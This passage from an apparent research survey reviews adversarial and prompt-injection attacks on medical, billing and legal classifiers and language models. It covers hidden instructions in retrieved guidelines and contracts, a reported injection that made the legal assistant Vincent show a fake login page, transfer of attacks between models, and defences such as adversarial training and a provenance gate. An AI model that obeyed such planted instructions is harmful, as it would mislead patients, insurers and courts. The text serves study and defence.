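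In the weaker version, the model's answers often exposed the attack by citing an institutional prescribing note as the reason. In the stronger version, no answer mentioned an instruction, and nifedipine appeared among other reasonable drugs. A second attack aimed to make the model omit diagnoses. In one case, the summary of a clean letter included a kidney cancer, but the summary of the altered letter contained only general reassurance. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers and flagged almost none from this second attack.

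Neither task was classification, but if the summary omits the kidney cancer, a coding system that works from the summary can't assign the cancer's code, even with a perfect classifier.

Lee, Jang and Choi (*MPIB*, 2026) tested 13 older open models on medical questions, placing hostile instructions inside documents that a search system might retrieve, such as a fake update to a guideline. Without any defence, 53.1 to 92.2 percent of answers were at least moderately harmful, and 1.6 to 64.1 percent were severely harmful, depending on the model. The rates of severe harm were lower because many of the failures were in how an answer was framed or what it cited, rather than in dangerous advice.

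The higher figures may be inflated because Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge harm and counted every unreadable verdict as unsafe. Over a quarter of the verdicts on attacked cases were unreadable. But unreadable verdicts can't explain all of the measured harm. Qwen-2.5-32B had the lowest rate of severe harm, 1.6 percent, so almost none of its verdicts could have been unreadable, yet 59.4 percent of its answers were still at least moderately harmful. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each apparently rests on just 64 cases.

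*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports an even higher rate, with injections succeeding in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with commercial models. Some injections included fabricated guidelines and meta-analyses, so they mixed instructions with false evidence. The study also tested conversations with patients rather than records, so it provides little evidence about an instruction buried in a long file.

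### Choosing from a fixed list

There appears to be no published test of hidden instructions in insurance claims or ICD coding. The closest substitute is *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which planted instructions in industrial product documents and had language models produce compliance records from them. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 59.0 percent for customs classification and 64.0 percent for chemical hazard classification. Both tasks resemble billing because a model assigns an official category based on a description supplied by an interested party. But the rates combine several kinds of attack, including some that only aimed to break the output format, so they don't measure how often the model assigned the wrong category.

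Jev, the typed decision model that LEVER attacked, was far more resistant. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested it on 510 cases in which a software assistant had to choose its next action after reading a message or web page with a planted instruction. Jev chose the attacker's action in nine cases, or 1.8 percent. Adding an emphatic demand to disregard earlier instructions, which strengthens attacks on some chat models, reduced the number to zero. When the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and try 24 variations per case, the success rate rose to only 3.5 percent.

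Only one of those successes came from the 468 cases in which Jev clearly favored a safe action at the start and the planted text was only part of a longer message. About 17 came from the other 42 cases. Wu and Lim looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. If it holds for other documents, a hidden line in a long discharge summary would rarely overturn a clear decision, while a short email of borderline relevance would be at much greater risk.

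*FlipJev* (2026) is consistent with this. It tried common injections on an email task, using only decisions that Jev had made correctly and confidently, and none of those decisions flipped. LEVER's arguments flipped about a third of Jev's correct decisions, though on different tasks. For Jev at least, persuasion looks more dangerous than open commands. That may not be true of chat models, which developers train to follow instructions.

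### Contracts and disclosed emails

There is no comparable success rate for instructions hidden in legal documents. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted instructions in commercial contracts, but they measured how well other software detected the instructions, not how often a reviewing model followed them. They note that few real-world attacks on such systems have been documented. All three work for Ivo AI, which has a commercial interest in contract review.

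Their examples show that a party can hide an instruction in a contract without using white text. The party can write it as an ordinary clause that tells automated reviewers what to record, or disguise it as a leftover drafting note, which it could later explain as an accident. A lawyer might skim past either. Some clauses addressed to software are harmless, though, such as one asking that every summary include the contract's effective date.

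Heimann and colleagues also include statements that give no instruction, such as a claim that lawyers have already settled the point in question. A person would check this claim, but a model may accept it. If the contract guarantees service levels and a later clause denies that it does, a model that answers "no guarantee" is wrong. If the clause instead says that the terms are in a side letter, it could be true, and a lawyer would have to see the letter before deciding which answer is correct.

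The best-documented successful attack on a legal tool targeted an AI assistant and did not involve a classification label. According to the Jones Walker article, in December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor hid text in a document and asked Vincent, the assistant made by the legal research company vLex, to extract the document's quotations. Vincent's output then displayed a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

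Smith thinks the danger in legal disclosure is easy to overstate, because people wrote most of the documents in a typical case before anyone expected a dispute and had no reason to include instructions for a reviewer's software. He sees the main risk in documents that people write once they expect litigation. His reasoning does not cover a party that later doctors its old emails.

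## Whether an attack made for one model works on another

TextFooler, DeepWordBug and LEVER all select their changes by querying the target model. An attacker who can't query a hospital's, insurer's or court's model has to develop the changes on a substitute and hope they also fool the real system. If they do, the attack has transferred. How much practical danger the laboratory results imply depends largely on how often attacks transfer.

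### Counting transfers

The transfer rate is the share of documents altered to fool one model (the source) that fool another (the target). The rate depends heavily on which documents are in the denominator. In an invented example, an attacker alters 200 discharge summaries, and 80 of them fool the source model. The target, a hospital's model, mislabels 40 of those 80, including 10 that it had already mislabelled before they were altered.

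| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, among documents that fooled the substitute | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| New errors, among those the hospital's model first labelled correctly | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| New errors, among documents that fooled the substitute | 30 of 80 | 37.5% |
| New errors, among all altered documents | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The last row is the relevant one for a billing office that wants to change the codes on all 200 summaries, but many papers report a measure closer to the one in the first row.

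Li and colleagues then divide the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the target. One trigger transferred to a BERT-based model on 6 percent of Yelp reviews, and a trigger made for that model succeeded on 14 percent, so the normalised score was 0.44. This is a sensible way to compare models that differ in robustness, but the transferred trigger still succeeded on 6 percent of the reviews, not 44 percent.

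### Why two models make the same mistake

Two classifiers can share a weakness because they learned from the same data. If "mastectomy" appears almost only in breast cancer reports, any model trained on those reports will probably rely on that word, whatever the model's design. An attacker can sometimes guess such words without using a model, as with the label names in the pathology experiment.

Models can also share parts. Developers often train a small classifier on top of a pre-trained encoder such as BERT, which turns text into vectors. If two hospitals use the same encoder and a changed word shifts its vectors in a misleading direction, both classifiers receive those vectors.

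Tokenisation matters most obviously for typos, because word-based models, BERT and models that read letter by letter each represent them differently. In the main experiment on the question, it also mattered a great deal for synonyms, where it would be expected to matter less because most models recognise both the original word and its replacement.

### Sixty-three classifiers compared

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of transfer between text classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 models to sort news items by topic and to judge film reviews. The models differed in architecture, input unit (characters, word pieces or whole words), pretrained word vectors and number of layers. For each source model, the researchers attacked 1,000 texts with synonym swaps, then tested the other models on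 500 of the altered texts that had fooled it.

Some targets are easier to fool than others, so Yuan and colleagues also measured a base rate for each one, which is the transfer rate between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. They then compared models that differed in only one respect. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the base rate for a greedy attack and for a genetic one, which combines the best of many altered texts.

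| Difference between source and target | News, greedy | Film reviews, greedy | News, genetic | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, but the differences are close to zero for the genetic attack. A hospital therefore can't rely on an unusual tokeniser to protect it from attacks that an outsider develops on a substitute model.

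Transfer also depends on the direction. With the greedy attack on news, texts made on recurrent networks fooled models of the BERT family 19 percent of the time, while texts made on the BERT family fooled recurrent networks 36 percent of the time. Within the BERT family, which here included RoBERTa and the smaller ALBERT, the rate was 40 percent. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few keywords had less effect. An attacker who knows nothing about the target would do better by attacking several different substitute models at once, since transfer improved as the researchers added models, though the gains shrank after six.

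They also condensed the attack on six models into a list of word swaps that anyone can apply without querying a model. With up to 30 percent of the words changed, the list fooled the 63 models on 69 percent of news items on average, about the same as a direct greedy attack that needed 176 queries per item. For the BERT family alone, the figure was 33 percent. A simpler list, based only on how often each word occurs with each label in the training data, reached 40 percent on news and 79 percent on film reviews, where the full list reached 88. So, at least on film reviews, associations between words and labels that all the models learned from the data can explain most of the transfer.

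Some of the substituted words are poor synonyms. One rule changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, and an altered news item refers to "Chairman Bush". The experiment also favored the attacker because all 63 models were trained on the same data, and an outsider will seldom have the hospital's records.

### Triggers and shared word vectors

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested whether three-word triggers transfer between models with different architectures and word vectors. They concluded that triggers often transfer between models that use the same vectors. They scored each transferred trigger relative to the target model's own, so a score above 1 means the transferred trigger did better. Triggers made on a recurrent network with BERT vectors scored 0.67 to 1.56 on other models with BERT vectors, but at most 0.37 on models with GloVe or FastText, two older sets of word vectors. The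 trigger that scored 1.56 fooled its target on only about a quarter of the film reviews, and its score was high because the target's own trigger had worked on even fewer.

Results for the older vectors are less consistent. Triggers transferred between GloVe and FastText models with scores of 0.70 to 1.00 on film reviews, despite the different vectors, but with scores of only 0 to 0.31 on Yelp reviews. Li and colleagues kept the vectors fixed while training the classifiers, but a hospital that adjusts its encoder to its own notes might end up with a model less like the attacker's.

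Triggers can also transfer between models trained on different data. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* created triggers using a model trained on one collection of film reviews and tested them on a model trained on another. The second model's accuracy fell by 18 to 34 percent. This is a little like moving an attack between classifiers trained at two different hospitals, though hospital records may have less wording in common than film reviews, which use much the same words for praise.

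Transfer rates for other attacks from those years vary widely, so no single rate holds across attacks on text classifiers. Jin and colleagues found only moderate transfer for TextFooler. Both they and *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) found that transfer was weaker in text classification than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024), however, reports success rates above 80 percent when adversarial texts made on BERT were tried on a convolutional network, and vice versa.

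### Large language models as sources and targets

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers larger models, but the rates are hard to compare.

| Source | Target | Texts | Success | Counted among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT or RoBERTa | Llama Guard 2 | Hateful and harmless statements | 8–15% | Texts that fooled the source |
| Four small models together | Llama 3 8B | News; Yelp reviews | 38.7%; 65.0% | Texts the target first got right, ten tries each |
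| The same four | Mistral 7B | News; Yelp reviews | 41.6%; 72.9% | The same |
| The same four | GPT-3.5 | News; Yelp reviews | 32.3%; 64.4% | The same |
| Llama 3 70B | Ready-made classifiers | Spam, hate speech, toxic comments, fake news | 82–100% | Texts that fooled the source |
| GPT-4o | The same classifiers | The same | 68–100% | Texts that fooled the source |

The first row comes from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025). Llama Guard 2 is a language model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. Direct attacks with access to its internals succeeded 80.5 percent of the time, far more often than texts made to attack another model. The average transfer rate was low, but it was higher for toxic statements, the ones somebody would want to get past a filter. For those, 31 to 42 percent of the attacks transferred.

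On a second dataset of rude comments, the overall transfer rate was only 1.8 to 3.1 percent. Furniturewala and Zubiaga counted an attack as transferred only if the model had classified the original comment correctly, and Llama Guard recognised only about 6.5 percent of the original toxic comments, so the low rate isn't a sign of robustness.

The next three rows come from *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack designed to transfer between models. The attack combines the scores of four small substitute models (ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network) and weights them differently in each run so that the altered texts don't all exploit the same model. In each run it changes more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words where the changes matter least. It favours texts that still mislead the substitutes after another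 synonym swap, since a text that barely misleads them may fail on the target. The attacker sends the ten best versions to the target and counts the attack as a success if any of them works.

An older method that ran TextFooler on a group of models fooled the same three targets on only 9 to 17 percent of texts. The new attack also fooled Google's commercial sentiment service on 75 percent of a sample of Yelp reviews and Alibaba's on 64 percent. Allowing ten tries raises these rates, though. If the tries were independent, a 10 percent chance per try would produce a 65 percent success rate. Ten versions of one review are not independent, so the true chance per try is probably higher, but a billing office that can submit a claim only once shouldn't expect 65 percent. The evaluation also measures only success rates, not whether people would still give the altered texts their original labels.

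The last two rows are from the attack by Sultana and colleagues, which uses several language models together to rewrite a text. The targets were mostly ready-made classifiers for particular tasks, although Sultana and colleagues describe them as other large language models, so the test doesn't show transfer from one chat model to another. The transfer rates also count only texts that succeeded against the source model. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 51.5 percent of spam text messages, and 86.3 percent of those successes transferred, or about 44 percent of all the messages attacked.

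The highest transfer rates may partly reflect rewrites that changed the correct label. In one example, the attack removed an insult from a hateful tweet and left a polite sentence. In another, the false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he "supported" it, which may be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites neutralised the original. If a rewrite changes the correct label, every good classifier should give the new label, so the "attack" will transfer almost perfectly. A transfer rate near 100 percent is therefore a reason to check the labels.

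The best evidence that attacks transfer between large language models in medicine comes from an experiment by Hong and colleagues. Distracting sentences they chose using one model also misled nine others. Distractions may transfer well because different models learn the same associations between medical terms. However, the experiment used exam questions rather than patient records.

### Clinical and legal documents

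As of October 2026, no published study appears to have altered clinical or legal documents to fool one text classifier and then measured how often they fool another. Mondal attacked BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and the other models separately. Raj and Devi's court results would partly measure transfer if all four models received the same altered cases, but the paper does not state whether they did.

Medical research on transfer has concentrated on images. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* adds a faint noise pattern to tissue images, and *When Background Matters* (2026) alters both the image and the text given to a medical model. Neither attack shows whether a misspelled discharge summary would fool a hospital's coding software.

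Experiments on reviews and news items are a reasonable guide to why attacks transfer. A billing model built on a widely used encoder and trained on public records is probably easier to imitate than one with private data and its own tokeniser. Legal-BERT, for example, has a word-piece vocabulary built from scratch, so greedy attacks made on ordinary BERT might transfer to it less well. But the transfer rates from these experiments can't be carried over, because doctors at different hospitals use different templates and abbreviations, and a word that indicates a diagnosis in one hospital's notes may be routine in another's. Most of the rates also count any wrong label as a success, whereas a billing attack needs one particular code out of thousands.

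Transfer is also hard to test between courts because the labels differ. Raj and Devi's European model identifies human rights violations, while their US model sorts cases by subject, so testing whether an attack on one works on the other would make little sense. A fair test between jurisdictions would need two courts that decide the same kind of question.

### Updates and long documents

When a vendor retrains its model, a document prepared to fool the old version becomes a transfer attack on the new one. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest that many such documents would no longer fool the model. With a greedy attack on news text, the transfer rate was only about 44 percent between convolutional networks and 40 percent within the BERT family. The rate may be higher between two versions of one product, which would probably be more alike than the models in these groups, since those also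 differed in size or input.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that updating models with further training often made them easier to attack, even when their accuracy improved. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-2 became 3.67 percent more accurate on average, but the success rate of attacks rose by 20.4 percent. The effect was less consistent in some newer models. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, attacks became more successful in only 42 percent of the training runs.

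Longer documents give an attacker more words to change. Against BERT, the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 70 percent of single sentences from film reviews and 99 percent of full-length reviews. But the word-swap list by Yuan and colleagues succeeded less often on full-length reviews (26 percent) than on single sentences (38 percent), so length alone doesn't guarantee transfer.

With very long documents, whether an attack transfers also depends on which part each model reads. Suppose an attacker uses a substitute model that reads the whole text and spreads 30 changes evenly over a US Supreme Court case of average length, 5,853 words. A target that reads only the last 512 tokens would receive fewer than three of them. If the substitute instead reads only the end, all 30 changes will be there, and a target that reads only the beginning will receive none. A target that reads everything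 will receive all 30, along with thousands of unaltered words that may still indicate the correct label.

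## Defences and how well they hold

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the defended model and reporting how many documents it still labels correctly. This figure can make the model look safer than it is. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, compare it with robust accuracy, the share of documents that a model $f$ labels correctly however the attacker alters them. If $B(x)$ is the set of all altered versions of document $x$ that the rules allow, robust accuracy is

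$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y].$$

An attack searches for an altered version of a document that the classifier gets wrong, and it may miss one that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a stricter test. Most of the studies below do not report one.

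### Training on altered documents

Adversarial training adds altered documents to the training data with their original labels. For their court models, Raj and Devi minimised the combined loss

$$L = L_{nat} + \gamma L_{adv}, \qquad L_{nat} = L_\theta(X, y), \qquad L_{adv} = L_\theta(A_\theta(X,y),\, y).$$

$X$ is the text of a case, $y$ is its label and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $A_\theta(X,y)$ is the altered version of the case that the synonym attack produces against the model with its current weights, and $\gamma$ sets how much the altered cases count. The model trained for three passes on the original cases, then for seven on a mixture of original and altered cases. Each of the seven passes used newly altered cases, because the words that fool a model change as it learns.

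The table shows the percentage accuracy of H-BERT, the model that processes a whole case in chunks.

| Training | Test cases | European Court of Human Rights | US Supreme Court | Supreme Court of India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 81.03 | 78.02 | 74.89 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 39.18 | 43.19 | 37.21 |
| With back-translation | Attacked | 46.10 | 45.02 | 42.03 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 83.67 | 78.09 | 71.53 |
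| Adversarial | Attacked | 69.32 | 61.53 | 58.29 |

Adversarial training recovered 72 percent of the accuracy that H-BERT had lost under attack on the European cases, and a little over half on the other two collections. It lowered clean accuracy by about three points on the Indian cases and not at all on the others. But the Indian task has only two labels, so 58 percent accuracy under attack is not much better than random guessing.

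Back-translation adds paraphrases to the training data by translating each case into French and back. These paraphrases helped far less, by 2 to 7 points, probably because they weren't chosen for their effect on the model.

The size of the improvement depends on how Raj and Devi tested the retrained models. They fed in 1,000 adversarial examples "as earlier", which could mean that they ran the attack again on each retrained model or that they reused texts made against the old models. Running the attack again would measure what it can still do. Reusing the old texts would show only that old attacks transfer poorly to a retrained model, and a new attack might do much more damage.

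Results were similar for clinical text. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021), Moradi and Samwald retrained four BERT-type models on texts altered by misspellings, word swaps or both. The attacks included HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextFooler. Across five tasks, scores rose by an average of 11.3 points under attack and 2.4 points on clean text.

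The task closest to document classification was labelling sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. The best model scored 92.8 percent on clean sentences and about 69 percent under attack. After training on both kinds of change, it scored 94.9 percent on clean sentences and 86.0 percent under attack.

The gain on clean text may come mostly from having more training data. It was largest on the task with the fewest training examples (675 sentence pairs) and smallest on the one with the most (190,000 sentences). A hospital with plenty of labelled notes would probably see a smaller gain.

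In Moradi and Samwald's tests, training on misspellings alone raised scores under attack by an average of 11.5 points, training on word swaps alone by 9.2, and training on both by 13.2. Each score combined all the attacks, so the scores don't show how well a model trained only on misspellings resists synonyms. Moradi and Samwald also used the same attack methods for training and testing, and they don't report whether they ran new attacks against the retrained models.

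Adversarial training can also teach a model something false. In one example, TextFooler-style swaps changed "acute STEMI" (a type of heart attack) to "severe STEMI". "Acute" describes how recent or sudden an illness is and "severe" how bad it is, and many ICD codes distinguish acute from chronic disease. A coding model trained on thousands of such pairs, always with the original label, may learn to ignore the difference. Its accuracy under the same attack would then rise, because the test contains the same kind of bad synonym.

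This is a particular worry for the court models because their similarity limit lets so much through. A fair evaluation would include small edits that change the correct label, such as replacing "denies" with "reports", and check that the model changes its answer.

The method also requires many model queries for long documents. If a developer altered only a tenth of the 5,000 US Supreme Court cases used for training, ranking their words would take almost 3 million queries per pass for a model that processes the full text.

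### Taking away the telling words

The label-name filter in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* reduces accuracy much less, losing only ten correct labels out of 1,272 on unaltered pathology reports.

With the filter in place, adding three copies of "breast", "sarcoma" or "lymphoma" left micro F1 at exactly 0.9544, wherever in the report they appeared. Without the filter, three copies of "breast" at the end had cut it to 0.2335. Misspelling the label names or replacing them all with one name gave 0.9583. (That is five more correct reports than with no attack at all. The filter alone shouldn't cause this, so the two tests may have used separately trained copies of the model.)

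The score stayed the same because the filter deletes the added word before the network processes the report. The filter fully defends against words on its list but not against any others. An attacker who knows about it could add "mastectomy" or "mammary" instead.

The filter lowers clean accuracy only slightly, which means that other words in the reports identify the cancer almost as well as the label names do. Any of those words might work in an attack, but Fatehi and colleagues tested the filter only against label names. A tougher test would search for triggers on the filtered model, or count which of the remaining words occur most often with each label.

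A related method hides a whole category of words during training. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, used it on a model that labels medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. An article's subject should not affect this label, but their baseline model had learned to rely on it. In half the training articles, they replaced the names of diseases, drugs, genes, body parts, places and bodily functions with general markers such as "disorder" or "chemical".

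Domain-adversarial training has also been tried. A second classifier predicts the article's subject from the vector that the main model produces. Training reverses the signal from this classifier, so the main model learns to produce vectors that reveal less about the subject. Despite its name, the method does not involve altered documents.

For the test, a program used a medical dictionary to replace every term in the same six groups with another term of the same kind. For instance, it replaced "colorectal cancer" with a late-stage bladder cancer, which doesn't change whether the article reports a case-control study. The program also deleted, inserted or swapped some words at random.

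| Training | Micro F1, clean | Micro F1, altered | Correct labels lost after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masked terms | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking accounted for nearly all of the improvement in robustness and did not reduce performance on clean articles. Masking terms in every training article instead of half of them gave worse scores on both tests (0.661 and 0.591). The model seems to need some training articles with the real terms left in.

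Masking also made the model's confidence a slightly less reliable guide to its accuracy on altered articles, with the average gap between the two rising from 0.166 to 0.183. This is a drawback if people use confidence to choose which documents to check.

The masked model still lost a fifth of its correct labels, even though the program did not choose replacements to mislead it. An attacker who did would probably do more damage. The test also favoured the defence because it changed the same groups of terms that the training had masked.

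Disease-name masking would be hard to use for billing. A disease name is irrelevant to whether an article reports a randomised trial, but it is the main evidence for a billing code. If a hospital masked "pneumonia", its coding model would have little basis for assigning the pneumonia code.

### Models that should rely only on relevant facts

Chen and colleagues wanted their court models to base predictions on facts that could have caused the ruling rather than on punctuation or words such as "the". They used software to extract simple statements from each text, each with a subject, a verb and an object, and treated the words in those statements as the relevant ones.

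One of their two models, called CASAM, uses this information to change the attention scores in Legal-BERT, which determine how strongly each word influences the others. If $S$ contains the original scores, the new ones are

$$S' = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\, S \odot A,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the extracted statements link words $i$ and $j$ and 0 if they don't. Linked pairs keep their score, while all other pairs keep only a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The other model, CIESAM, leaves the attention scores alone and gives Legal-BERT a condensed version of the case together with the original.

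Neither CIESAM nor CASAM lost accuracy on unaltered documents. Micro F1 for predicting which provisions the European Court of Human Rights found violated rose from 72.3 with Legal-BERT to 73.4 with CIESAM and 73.8 with CASAM. The gains on the other two tasks were at most 0.8 points.

Chen and colleagues measure robustness with a "certified ratio", which is how often a prediction stayed the same after one of the small edits that their legal experts had suggested. This is weaker than the name implies, because "certified" in robustness research normally means a proven lower limit on accuracy for every permitted change. The ratio counts unchanged wrong predictions too, so a model that always answered "no violation" would score 100 percent. It also guarantees nothing about edits outside the test or about several edits at once.

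By this measure, the improvement was tiny. When the edit covered one word in a European case, 99.66 percent of Legal-BERT's predicted rulings stayed the same, compared with 99.75 percent for CASAM and 99.54 percent for CIESAM. CIESAM did worse than Legal-BERT on all eight kinds of edit in this task. The paper's text claims that both models beat Legal-BERT by at least 14 percent, but its results table contradicts this.

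Even at 99.75 percent, a 500-word case would still contain on average 1.25 words that an attacker could cover to change CASAM's prediction. The researchers also planned to use the same kinds of edit to pick the best version of each model during training, so the test was not entirely new to the models.

### Spelling-tolerant encodings

The defence in *Robust Encodings* comes with a guarantee, unlike the "certified ratio", but only against typos. It replaces each word with a code before the classifier receives the text, and is designed to give a word and all its likely typos the same code. If "tracheostomy" and "tacheostomy" have the same code, the classifier receives the same input for both, so the typo has no effect. The system computes $f_\alpha(x) = g(\alpha(x))$, where $\alpha$ does the encoding and $g$ is an ordinary classifier, such as BERT, trained on encoded text.

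The difficulty is that two words can share a typo. For example, "hypetension" is one letter away from both "hypertension" and "hypotension", which are opposite conditions. If the two words have different codes, "hypetension" can match only one of them, and an attacker can use it to disguise the other. If they have the same code, the classifier can't distinguish high blood pressure from low.

Jones and colleagues tried two ways of grouping words. The stricter one gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of shared typos. It protects best against typos but merges some words needlessly, such as "at" and "about". The other looks for the grouping $C$ with the best balance,

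$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\, \mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\, \mathrm{Stab}(C).$$

Stability, $\mathrm{Stab}$, is higher when each word's typos map to fewer different codes. Fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}$, is higher when common words have their own codes. The weight $\gamma$ (unrelated to the one in adversarial training) sets the balance between the two. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most common of those words.

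The attacker in this study may put one typo in every word, in any combination. That produces too many versions of a sentence to test one by one, but the encodings reduce them to a few sequences of codes. The researchers could run the classifier on every sequence and calculate its exact robust accuracy. BERT with the encodings averaged 71.3 percent on six general language tasks. Against a simple greedy attack, BERT averaged 35.3 percent with a typo corrector and 12.2 percent with ordinary data augmentation. These last two figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, so the real advantage of the encodings may be even larger.

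No adaptive attack within these rules can push accuracy below 71.3 percent, because the calculation covers every permitted typo. This limit does not apply to attacks that use two typos in one word, synonyms, inserted words or hidden instructions, which the rules exclude.

The typo attack on billing codes made one error in each chosen word, so this defence would be well suited to it. But the exact calculation is harder for long documents. If only 20 words in a discharge summary have two possible codes each, there are about a million sequences to test. The stricter grouping avoids this by giving each word and its typos a single code, but it would merge more medical terms. Besides the two blood pressure conditions, it would merge "ileum", part of the small bowel, with "ilium", part of the hip bone.

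### Comparing the document with something else

All the defences so far change the model or its input. Another approach is to look for signs that someone has altered the document. For clinical summaries, Moradi and Samwald mention a check that the summary is consistent with the patient's other data. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind LEVER, proposed it in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*.

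Checking a model's output against the rest of the record makes sense as a defence because an attack on the text does not change the other data. For example, if typos hide a heart bypass from a coding model, the operating theatre's log and the blood tests still fit a bypass. The mismatch suggests that something is wrong with the text or with the model's reading of it.

A strict check that compares a clinical note with the patient's other data would raise many false alarms, because the two can disagree even in honest records, for instance when the note describes an old illness that no longer affects the test results. An attacker who knows about the check can choose a wrong label that fits the other data, such as a more expensive code for a complication that doesn't show up in blood tests. A provider who controls both the note and the other data could alter them together.

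A digital court filing or medical letter allows a simpler comparison, between the text that software extracts from the file and the text that a person can see on the page. The steps are:

1. Extract the text from the file as usual.
2. Turn each page into a picture and run optical character recognition on it.
3. Line up the two texts and flag any passage that occurs only in the first.

Comparing a file's text with what character recognition reads from the page image would immediately reveal white type on a white page, as in the Connecticut motion. The check would also protect conventional classifiers from hidden words. It should look for whole phrases missing from the recognised text and ignore differences of a letter or two, since character recognition makes mistakes.

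A careful attacker could make the two texts match by choosing a shade of grey that character recognition picks up but a busy reader overlooks. The comparison also can't catch a visible instruction, such as one written as an ordinary contract clause. The Brazilian system Galileu shows that screening can work in a real court, but one blocked petition is little evidence of how often such screening fails.

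Using only the text from the picture would remove white type but expose the system to the attacks on scans that Guha and colleagues demonstrated. A clinical note in plain text has no page to compare with, so the software would instead have to remove invisible characters and convert look-alike letters from other alphabets.

### The Provenance Gate

None of these comparisons would stop LEVER's comments, which are visible, clearly labelled and free of instructions. Wang and colleagues designed the Provenance Gate for this case. It has the model decide again without the outside comments and keeps that decision. It does not judge whether a comment is true, persuasive or malicious.

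The application must know who wrote each piece of text. Let $s_0$ be the record, $A$ any additions from people with authority to change the facts, and $U$ the comments from everyone else. With $M$ for the model, $q$ for the question and $\oplus$ for adding text, the gate works with three decisions:

$$d_b = d(M(s_0,q)), \qquad d_n = d(M(s_0 \oplus A \oplus U,\, q)), \qquad d_T = d(M(s_0 \oplus A,\, q)).$$

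The gate uses three decisions: the decision before any additions ($d_b$), the decision with everything included ($d_n$), and the trusted decision without the outside comments ($d_T$). It returns $d_T$ and, if $d_n$ differs, reports that the outside comments would have changed the result. When there are no authorised additions, $d_T$ equals $d_b$, which the application already has, so the defence needs no extra query. Otherwise, it needs one.

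Checking only when the decision changes would require fewer checks, but an attacker could exploit this. Suppose a record supports approving physiotherapy, and the insurer's reviewer then adds that the patient has already completed the course. The correct decision is now to refuse. If the provider's comments cause the model to keep approving, the decision doesn't change, so the check would never run.

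The gate also uses the model to estimate whether an authorised addition changes the decision rule instead of the facts. A person must review the case if the addition changes the decision and the model does not give at least a 50 percent probability that the rule is unchanged. A person must also review it if the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions.

The gate's output depends only on $d_b$, $d_T$ and the answer about the rule, all of which the model computes from the record, the question and the authorised additions. Outside comments are not among these inputs, so no wording of them can change the output, even if the attacker knows exactly how the gate works. The comments can affect only $d_n$, which determines whether the gate reports an attempt.

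The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which was nearly true of Jev, and that the application labels every piece of text correctly. It doesn't guarantee a correct decision, because if the model misjudges the original record, the gate preserves the mistake.

The table compares the gate with other defences for Jev. The middle column shows how many of LEVER's 75 successful attacks each defence blocked when the researchers replayed them. The last column shows how far the number of successful attacks fell on a subset of about 60 items when LEVER could search for new comments against the defence.

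| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked, of 75 | Fall in successes against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the comments are unverified opinions | 41 | 30% |
| Enclosing the comments in markers | 43 | 30% |
| Replacing every space in the comments with a marker | 37 | 24% |
| Repeating the task after the comments | 31 | 38% |
| Sending uncertain answers to a person | 48 | 38% |
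| Discarding comments that appear to change the rule | 49 | 62% |
| Provenance Gate | 75 | Not attacked |

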